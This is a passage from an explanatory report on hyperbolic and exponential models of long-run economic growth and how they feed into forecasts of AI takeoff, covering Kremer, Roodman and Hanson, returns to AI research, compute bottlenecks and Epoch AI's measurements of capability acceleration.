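Whether a model has a blow-up date depends on a detail of its equations. Kremer adapted his model from one that the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988, in which population and technology also drive each other. As Roodman explains, Lee made the growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology, whereas Kremer made them depend on powers. Lee's version produces double exponentials, so it has no blow-up date. Ord's examples A·log A and A² differ in the same way.

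### Regions cut off from one another

Kremer's theory also predicts differences between regions. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If these regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors, so their technology and population density should have grown faster. The table compares population densities around 1500 with those Kremer calculated from his equation.

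| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², estimated | People per km², calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set the constant) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | not calculated |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if population had no effect on technology, the chance of the five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

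This is good evidence that small, isolated populations invent less, although a large landmass also offers more plants and animals to domesticate. It is weaker evidence for hyperbolic growth. The equation gives the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated density. To match the Old World, Kremer had to set inventiveness about six times higher than his world data imply. At that setting, the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4% a year in 1500, more than five times the estimated world rate, and would have reached infinity about 73 years later. Kremer suggests that the estimate for 10,000 BCE may be too low, and that ideas may have spread slowly within the Old World.

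### Simulated histories

In Kremer's regressions, a random shock affects growth in only one interval, whereas a real plague or early invention affects all later growth. Roodman therefore built a model in which small shocks arrive at every moment and feed into later growth. The growth rate is roughly s·y^B, plus a small constant to account for knowledge and equipment wearing out, plus the shock. He fitted the model to his series for world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019.

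Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. This is 11 standard errors above zero, the value for exponential growth. With B at 0.55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before. Half of the simulated paths that start from output in 2019 reach infinity by 2047, and the chance that a path never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman had hoped that adding random shocks would make infinity possible but not inevitable.

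Errors in the ancient figures hardly affect the projected date of the blow-up. When Roodman multiplied or divided the oldest figures by 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. Recent data matter much more. With data only up to 2000, the median date is 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data makes it 16 years later, a sign that growth may have stopped being hyperbolic.

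A rough calculation shows why the date moved. On a smooth hyperbola, the time remaining is 1/(B·g), where g is the current growth rate. With B = 0.55, a blow-up 28 years after 2019 requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but output had grown by an average of only 3.7% a year since 2000.

The model also underpredicts growth during the Industrial Revolution. Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the years to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. When he did the same for 1870 and 1913, using all the data before each date, output was again above the 90th percentile. Since 1990, output has been persistently low relative to the model's predictions. If the model were right, actual output would be spread evenly across the percentiles instead of clustering near the top in one period and toward the bottom in another. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century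 growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than history would predict.

The model fits income per person even worse. When Roodman applied it to that series, the median simulated history exploded before 6600 BCE. This is a serious weakness, because total output rose mainly through population growth for most of history, while growth today comes largely from rising income per person.

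Roodman's case for taking acceleration seriously rests on theory as well as the fit. In the textbook growth model of Robert Solow and Trevor Swan, output grows steadily in the long run because the economist assumes that technology does. Roodman let every input, including technology and population, depend on output. Steady growth then requires the constants to balance exactly, just as B has to be exactly zero in the general equation. Otherwise growth fades or accelerates without limit. In two of his simulations, the starting levels of technology, capital and education differ by 0.3%, yet one economy sinks into permanent poverty and the other explodes around 1800.

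This argument can also be used against the models. Leading economies have grown steadily for a long time, so models in which steady growth almost never happens must be leaving something out.

Roodman does not expect infinite output. In another simulation, he added natural resources that economic activity uses up. Output shot upwards, the resources collapsed, and output fell to zero. He suggests that the infinities may instead indicate that the human project is "intrinsically unstable" and could grow explosively or collapse.

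### A sequence of exponentials

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) gives a doubling time for each exponential in its model of world output. The first version of the model is a sum of four exponentials.

| Mode | Doubling time | Largest part of the total from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE |
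| No clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The four exponentials have an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for Hanson's best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But the exponentials have an advantage in this comparison because they use eight constants to the hyperbola's three. Hanson also found no natural interpretation for the 58-year mode, which seems only to make the change from farming to industry gradual enough.

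He preferred a version with three modes and adjustable transitions. In it, hunting doubles output every 224,000 years, farming every 909 years and industry every 6.3 years, but the transition to industry is so slow that industry doesn't dominate until 2020. At that point, the world economy should have been growing at about 5.5% a year, on its way to 11%. Actual growth was 3.7%, so this model also failed to predict the recent slow growth.

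Hanson used the earlier jumps to forecast the next one. If growth sped up by as much as it had before, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson writes that each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than its predecessor. He concludes that this "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. The evidence is weak because the forecast is based on two or three past jumps.

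An endless series of such jumps leads to a blow-up date if, for example, each mode lasts for eight doublings and has a doubling time one hundredth of the previous mode's.

| Mode | Doubling time | Time for eight doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 15 years | 120 years |
| Next | 55 days | 1.2 years |
| Second new mode | 13 hours | 4.4 days |
| Third new mode | 8 minutes | 1 hour |

Infinitely many modes would fit into about 121.2 years. On average, the growth rate rises 100-fold each time output rises 256-fold, which gives a B of about 0.83. At a coarse enough scale, the sequence of modes looks like a hyperbola with steps.

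Nearly all of the 121 years belong to the industrial mode. Counting from 1903, the blow-up would have come in 2024, but a ninth doubling in the industrial mode would delay it until 2039. The date is therefore little more than a guess about when the present mode will end. Hanson thinks it quite unreasonable to expect an infinite series of modes, but expecting one more jump requires a much weaker assumption.

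### How much the ancient figures can show

Most of the evidence for acceleration before 1500 is guesswork. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reports that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He finds "very little empirical support" for hyperbolic growth before modern times and thinks a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well.

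Several studies that appear to confirm one another share the same sources. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (What We Owe the Future, 2023) traces most of Kremer's figures to a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The economic historian Angus Maddison also drew heavily on the atlas for dates before 1500. DeLong (1998) built a history of world output on Kremer's population figures, and Hanson used DeLong's series with new figures for the earliest dates. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy, also uses DeLong's data.

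Roodman made his own output series, but he too took ancient populations from the atlas. A record of world output before about 1800 is mostly population multiplied by a nearly constant income per person, so it can't provide much independent support for a hyperbola in output.

Combining sources can even create an apparent acceleration. In *World population 500BC*, Collins examined a series of low estimates in which population seemed to surge before 400 BCE. The figure for 400 BCE came from a different author than the figures on either side, and when Collins separated the two sources, the surge became a gentle rise.

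Whether population growth sped up or slowed down before 1500 depends on whose estimates are used, especially for the year 1. Kremer's figures are 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rises from 0.037% a year in the first period to 0.061% in the second. The demographer John Durand's estimates, which Kremer reprints, have midpoints of 300 million for the year 1 and 510 million for 1500. If we use these midpoints and keep 4 million as the starting point, growth falls from 0.043% a year to 0.035%.

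When Garfinkel estimated B from population data up to 1700, he got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth. The result depends partly on the method. Kremer gave more weight to growth rates measured over long intervals, and found that larger populations grew significantly faster whichever year after 4000 BCE he ended the data. Without the weights, the relationship disappears in some periods, such as after the Black Death.

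Roodman replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post that Garfinkel had concentrated on whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy (B = 1), but that any B above zero leads to a blow-up. He also defended Kremer's regressions against the charge that they show only that growth has increased. Fitting a curve of the wrong shape leaves a pattern in the errors, and Kremer had checked for one.

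However, Kremer's check is only partly reassuring. The Durbin-Watson statistic is close to 2 when successive errors are unrelated and approaches 0 when each error resembles the last. In Kremer's weighted estimates from the full record, it is below 0.9, and it rises to 1.73 only after he splits the record at 200 BCE and 1970. A single smooth relationship therefore misses something about the timing of growth, and so does Roodman's model.

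In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data but argued that discarding unreliable figures removes evidence against continuous acceleration as well as evidence for it. That leaves the period since 1500, when growth clearly accelerated over several centuries. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would produce much the same pattern. He added that potatoes and maize from the Americas probably caused much of the early rise in population, which makes those centuries a poor guide to the long-run trend.

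### Two centuries of steady growth

Data for recent centuries are much better, but they fit the hyperbola poorly. According to Roodman, US output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. At that rate it doubles every 41 years, so it has doubled nearly five times. If it had followed a hyperbola with B = 0.55, the fifth doubling would have taken about a fifth as long as the first.

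Davidson argues that 120 years of steady growth is not enough to rule out a future increase in the growth rate. That is a good reason not to be certain, but nearly five doublings at a steady pace are substantial evidence against hyperbolic growth, regardless of how many years they took.

World output accelerated for part of this period, as populations grew and more countries industrialised. Countries that adopt existing technology can grow very quickly, but only until they catch up with the leaders. Roodman describes the conventional forecast for this century as growth slowing to 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is fading and countries have less catching up left to do.

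Falling fertility also weakens the theory behind the hyperbola. Births per woman worldwide fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s, so extra output no longer leads to extra people. Kremer shows that one theory can fit both the past acceleration and today's steady growth. In his example, the growth rate of technology rises in proportion to population while population depends on technology. Once population stops depending on technology and grows at a fixed rate, technology's growth settles at twice that rate, or 2% a year if population grows by 1%. If population stops growing, the growth rate of technology falls towards zero.

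The American record fits this explanation poorly. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, but economic growth per person stayed much the same. The amount of research also depends on the share of people who do it, which a country can raise.

That would help explain how growth stayed steady while research became less productive. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors argued in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find. Roodman cites their estimate that, in the US economy between 1930 and 2015, a 1% rise in productivity reduced the growth from a given research effort by about 3.1%. Each time productivity doubles, the country needs between eight and nine times as much research to keep growing at the same rate. It can't keep increasing the share of its people who do research indefinitely.

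Roodman replies that growth can keep accelerating while returns to research fall, because extra output also funds more capital and education and supports more people. In his example, growth remains unstable unless the exponent linking existing technology to new research is below −9. Adapting Bloom's method, he estimates the exponent at about −3, well above that threshold, but the example assumes that population responds to output. Over the full 12,000 years, he finds no clear trend in how productive research has been.

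Even steady exponential growth may be too optimistic for productivity. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by similar amounts, not similar percentages, which corresponds to B = −1 in the general equation. Professional forecasts also match this pattern better than an exponential. Income per person can still grow by a steady percentage for a time if capital and education keep increasing.

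### What each account has to explain away

Fitting a single hyperbola means treating two centuries of steady growth in the leading economy as a temporary departure from the trend. Roodman thinks that possibility is hard to rule out, because nobody has a convincing theory of why growth has been so steady. Hyperbolic growth would also require something to replace population in the feedback loop, and in arguments about AI takeoff, that replacement is AI.

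Hanson's sequence of growth modes lacks a theory. Hanson suggests that a faster mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology, but this doesn't identify the next threshold. Roodman replies that he has seen no simple set of differential equations that produces growth in episodes. Christiano adds that a model with more constants can match the past more easily, so a close fit is less impressive.

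Believers in a one-off transition have to explain why so many things changed at about the same time. Garfinkel lists several differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy sources, education, financial institutions and organised research. Christiano objects that a long list of separate causes would normally produce gradual change. Garfinkel replies that one change can set off another. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, for example, trade raised English wages, and high wages together with cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing.

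Farming is also a problem for this view. Garfinkel collected radiocarbon studies in which population surges when intensive agriculture begins in a region, although he thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that such data are useless for this question. If farming brought its own jump, history contains at least two transitions, and the one-off account starts to resemble Hanson's sequence.

Garfinkel thinks a noisy hyperbola and a transition are about equally plausible. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth. Christiano answers the question of whether history implies a takeoff soon with "maybe, maybe not", but he still considers this an important change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

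Output reaches infinity in some of Roodman's simulated histories, so its average across them is infinite. Roodman points out that the average stays infinite even if a forecaster gives the hyperbola only a little weight and a more conventional prediction the rest. But a forecaster who gives the hyperbola a 5% chance of being right, and expects steady growth otherwise, should put the chance of an explosion at no more than 5%.

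## The growth models used in arguments about AI takeoff

In Kremer's theory, growth was hyperbolic because a larger population had more ideas, which in turn supported a larger population. In arguments about AI takeoff, AI systems take the place of people. Better software lets a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software further. Whether this loop produces a hyperbola depends mainly on two constants in an equation that economists already used to model ordinary research.

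### The idea production function

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995. Applied to AI research, it is

dA/dt = δ · E^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is research effort and δ sets the overall pace. Quality usually means efficiency, so A doubles when the same result takes half as much computing power (compute).

The constant λ measures the returns to research effort at any one time. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%, because some duplicate one another's work. The constant β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives a growth rate of δ·E^λ·A^(−β). If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves each time the software doubles in quality.

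Software can still improve exponentially if research effort keeps growing. For the growth rate to stay constant, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which means

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

The fraction λ/β is the returns ratio, r. If research effort doubles in two years and r is 1.5, software doubles 1.5 times in those two years. Analysts can therefore estimate r from the record of human research, before AI automates any of that research.

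### When AI systems do the research

Under full automation, research effort is the number of AI researchers a company can run, which is its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large this workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is the fragment of text a language model produces at each step). AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's.

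If the amount of compute is fixed, E is proportional to A, and Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

This is the general growth equation with B = λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. After the software doubles, the next doubling takes 2^β times as much research as the last one, but the larger workforce does 2^λ times as much research each month. The next doubling therefore takes less time if λ is greater than β.

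Full automation is therefore not enough to cause an explosion. I. J. Good thought that one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may not if ideas get harder to find. When r is below 1, AI systems keep improving AI, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

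Chan and colleagues give an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. These values make r about 1.39 and B 0.39. Each doubling needs 2.01 times as much research as the last, but the workforce does 2.64 times as much a month, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software advances take to double training efficiency.

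| Doubling | Length in months | Months since the start | Software quality (start = 1) | Growth rate (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 128 | 6.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 512 | 11.4 |

After about 17 months, software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start. Li and colleagues calculate that the same equation reaches infinity after 19 months. Their figure of 16.65 months uses 4.5 months to set the initial growth rate, so the first doubling takes slightly less than 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues don't expect infinite progress. They say r must eventually fall below 1 because there are physical limits to what software can achieve on a given set of chips.

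Their value of λ is surprisingly high. A λ above 1 means that doubling the workforce immediately more than doubles the pace of research, the opposite of what happens when researchers duplicate one another's work. The returns ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, B would be 0.17 and the tenfold speed-up would take 37 months instead of 17.

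### Estimating the returns ratio

The values of λ and β come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 article for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers and compared its growth with improvements in software efficiency. Their central estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, which is entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, are consistent with either acceleration or slowdown.

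Paper counts are a weak measure of research effort. Language models use residual connections, a technique inspired by work in computer vision, so a count of papers on language leaves out some of the research behind them. Counting papers from more fields would include many unrelated to language models.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. With these weights, inputs grew slightly faster than efficiency, so r is about 0.96. But OpenAI also benefits from outside research. If outside effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, the true r is higher.

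Chan and colleagues describe other possible errors. Some advances, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so some of the measured software progress may have depended on growing compute. If so, r would be lower if compute stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. The estimates also measure the efficiency of training, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of using a trained model, and nobody knows whether r is the same for both.

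The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case against sustained acceleration. He argues that ideas get harder to find and that a process with many parts can't speed up much if some of them stay slow. The first point counts against assuming that r will stay above 1, but it doesn't refute these models, because β already accounts for it and r can still be above 1. The second is more serious, because Jones's equation combines all research effort into one number.

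### Scarce compute for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them. If effective research effort depends on the size of the AI workforce raised to the power 1/3, multiplied by the compute for experiments raised to the power 2/3, then doubling the workforce while that compute stays fixed raises effort by only about 26%, because 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26.

More generally, suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises research effort by a per cent. Then

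B = a·λ − β

and progress accelerates only if a × r is greater than 1. If a fixed number of humans do all the research, a is 0. If AI does all of it and nothing else is scarce, a is 1. With the λ and β in the table, acceleration requires an a of at least 0.72. When Ho and Whitfill apply their compute weight, a is one-third, which takes every one of their estimates below the threshold. Even an r of 1.9 becomes 0.63.

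The result depends heavily on the weight. If progress is proportional to research effort, a weight of two-thirds implies that researchers with a tenth of the compute would make progress almost 80% more slowly. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, reports that AI researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* thought the slowdown would be about 40%. A 40% slowdown implies a weight of about 0.22 and an a of 0.78. Multiplying that a by an r of 1.39 gives 1.08, just enough for acceleration.

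Both calculations assume that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which it can't. With one plausible setting, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. As the workforce grows and progress nears that limit, better software adds less and less to research effort, so *a* falls towards zero. Progress then slows as ideas get harder to find, so even this enormous speed-up would not produce hyperbolic growth.

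Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments reliably show what will work at a large scale, compute is less of a constraint. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that experts' forecasts rest on different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data on automation may not settle their disagreement.

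### Tasks that resist automation

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that any number of first-year students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. In this model, AI can improve in capability, by doing more of the tasks, or in efficiency, by doing the same tasks with less compute.

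Neither kind of improvement can sustain an explosion alone. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still have to do limit progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same compute over more tasks. The table shows the maximum increase in research output from unlimited AI labour under Tadepalli's main assumptions.

| Share of tasks only humans can do | Maximum increase in research output |
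|---|---|
| 50% | 6-fold |
| 10% | 370-fold |
| 1% | 130,000-fold |

AI never automates every task in this model, but growth can still be hyperbolic if the human share shrinks fast enough. Capability and efficiency each have their own returns ratio, and both ratios must exceed 1 for growth to be hyperbolic. Tadepalli uses the growth of the METR time horizon to estimate how quickly the human share is shrinking. His central estimate of the returns ratio is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

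An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations overall, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of that progress differ about tenfold, so better measurements could change the overall figure a great deal. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so the true chance is lower if experiments are a serious constraint.

Companies are automating research quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which show that the share of the company's research and development work that AI systems finished by themselves, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. But the best systems still can't do some research tasks. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 on research debugging, the model failed some tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Such failures are evidence that research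 isn't fully automated yet, but they can't show how long that will remain true.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current strength of this feedback. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute, each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents came into use, though it has been rising. By this rough calculation, AI is already speeding up AI research, but not yet enough to keep progress accelerating by itself.

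### Training runs and work that has to wait

A better design doesn't add to the workforce until someone has trained the new system. According to Chan and colleagues, the largest training runs can take three months or more. In their example, the third doubling takes 2.6 months, so that doubling and each later one would have to take less time than one of today's long training runs.

Companies could repeatedly improve an existing model instead of training a new one, or use efficiency gains to shorten training runs. But a company that uses a doubling in software efficiency to halve its training time can't also use that gain to train a more capable system. Forethought's main conclusions held when it included this trade-off in its simulation. These methods can't produce an actual infinity unless the generation time can approach zero, as Ord's theorem requires.

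*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar limit. When research is very fast, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly the feedback can build, and growing difficulty can later end it. But if companies share their improvements, progress can be self-amplifying across the industry even when it would not be within any single company.

Jones's equation also has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so in the equation an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Radford couldn't do this in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists developed the equation for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year. Full automation could increase research effort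 by several orders of magnitude within a few years, far outside the range in which anyone has tested the equation.

### Several feedback loops at once

AI can also speed up its own progress by designing better chips or, with robots, building more of them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of sectors in which research in one makes research in others more productive. They include technological feedback, in which better chips might make it possible to run more AI researchers, who design better software and chips, and economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

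*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives a simpler version of the condition, which is that the returns ratios of the loops add up to more than 1. With ratios of 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chip design, neither loop could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could. A bottleneck that rules out an explosion in software alone may therefore not rule one out for the whole industry.

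The 2026 paper includes a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. If AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, meaning a mathematical infinity, within six years. This figure is not a forecast. The model still reaches a singularity when it includes bottlenecks, provided AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also give rough odds that each loop would be enough for acceleration if people did nothing to slow it.

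| Feedback loop | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 50% |
| Chip design alone | 65% |
| Chip production alone | 80% |
| All three together | 90% |

The feedback loop that includes chip production is the most likely to accelerate, but it starts slowly because a chip factory takes years to build, whereas companies can use new software almost at once. An explosion that depends on chip production could therefore follow a hyperbola for a long time before growth became fast.

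### How fast and how far software could go

Forethought's 2025 simulations differ from a hyperbola in having a starting jump and a ceiling. They begin when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed from then on, and r falls as software approaches the limit of what is possible.

| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
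| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns ratio at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The effective workforce becomes 900 times larger, but the initial speed-up is much smaller because experiments still need compute and parallel work has diminishing returns. The room for improvement is harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first such system would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs over a lifetime of learning. They add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for better data and learning methods than people have. They say this part involves "a fair amount of guesswork".

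The median r of 1.2 is the result of a series of adjustments to an estimate for computer vision.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after their initial training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit larger hardware | 1.7 |
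| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

Without the first adjustment, which doubles the estimate, r would be about 0.6 and progress would slow down. The evidence for that doubling comes from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, so the conclusion that r is above 1 is fragile.

Forethought gives about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. These are years of overall progress at the recent pace. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software and half to growing compute, so an eightfold speed-up in software equals four years of overall progress per year. This exceeds the three-year threshold without further acceleration.

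In the median case there is hardly any acceleration. The constants give a B of only 0.05, so each doubling initially takes 97% as long as the one before. By the time software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit, measured in orders of magnitude, r has fallen to 1 and acceleration stops. The pace is then no more than about a third faster than it was just after the initial jump. The typical outcome is close to a much faster exponential that gradually slows, and a hyperbola describes only the early part of it. Ten years of progress would fit into one only if the initial jump were unusually large or r stayed above 1 for much longer.

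Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an earlier report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, likewise separates the initial jump in the speed of progress from any later acceleration. Soon after full automation, companies could run far more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers, so progress would be much faster than today whatever the returns ratio r. That ratio affects only whether progress then accelerates further.

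### Which arguments need a hyperbola

The term "intelligence explosion" is used for both possibilities. Chan and colleagues use it for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for AI capabilities that become infinite in finite time. A large enough one-off speed-up would count under the first definition but not the second, so two forecasters who expect the same curve could disagree about whether it contains an intelligence explosion.

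Few predictions about the effects of AI depend on the stricter definition. In Davidson's 2021 example of a fully automated economy, output settled into exponential growth of 35% a year, doubling about every two years, even after technology had stopped improving. This requires machines that can do nearly all the work, including building more machines. Growth becomes hyperbolic only if rising output also keeps improving technology.

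Hyperbolic growth is compatible with Paul Christiano's "slow takeoff". Under his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. On a smooth hyperbola, the first four-year doubling ends 4/(2^B − 1) years before the blow-up date, and the first one-year doubling ends 1/(2^B − 1) years before it. With Roodman's B of 0.55, these are 8.6 years and 2.2 years. The four-year doubling therefore ends well before the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow even though the curve reaches infinity within a decade of the four-year doubling's end.

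The same is true of any smooth hyperbola with B below 2. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense requires either stronger feedback than that or a sudden jump. For example, if the economy went straight from doubling every 20 years to doubling every six months, no four-year doubling would come first as a warning. The new growth could then be exponential, with no blow-up date.

Under hyperbolic growth, a later start can also mean a faster takeoff. Suppose AI takes over research when the world economy is twice as large, so that twice as much output is available to fund it. With B at 0.55 and the other constants unchanged, the time from that point to the blow-up is 68% of what it would have been with the smaller economy. A delay in reaching human-level AI would then leave less time to react once it arrived.

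## What measurements of AI progress show about the shape of the curve

In models of takeoff, progress speeds up once AI systems do a large share of the research. By several measures, AI progress has already sped up since 2024. The growth rate may have risen to a new steady level, or it may still be rising. Growth could lead to a blow-up date only if the rate keeps rising.

### Eight curves and four measures

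The broadest test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which covers four measures of what leading models can do:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of the METR time horizon
- an index of results on several mathematics tests
- an index of results on WeirdML, a coding test that gives a model five attempts and no outside tools

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the measure, t is time and the other letters are constants. The METR measure is the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means the time horizon itself grows exponentially.

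| Curve | Formula for y | What it means for the METR time horizon | Blow-up date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | exponential growth | no |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for two kinds of model | two exponentials | no |
| Line with at most one bend | chosen by the data | exponential growth that may change pace once | no |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c·ln t) | slightly faster than exponential | no |
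| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | growth rate rises by the same amount every month | no |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | growth rate rises as a power of time | no |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | double exponential | no |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | infinite at t₀ | yes |

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results, not by how closely they matched past data. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record and compared its predictions with the next six months of results. It then added one more data point and repeated the test.

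Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted best on every measure except WeirdML. Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, learn to work through a problem step by step before they answer. They started higher than other models and have improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate.

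A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. One possible reason is that companies did not train their models for such restricted conditions, but a bend would also be hard to detect because the record has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

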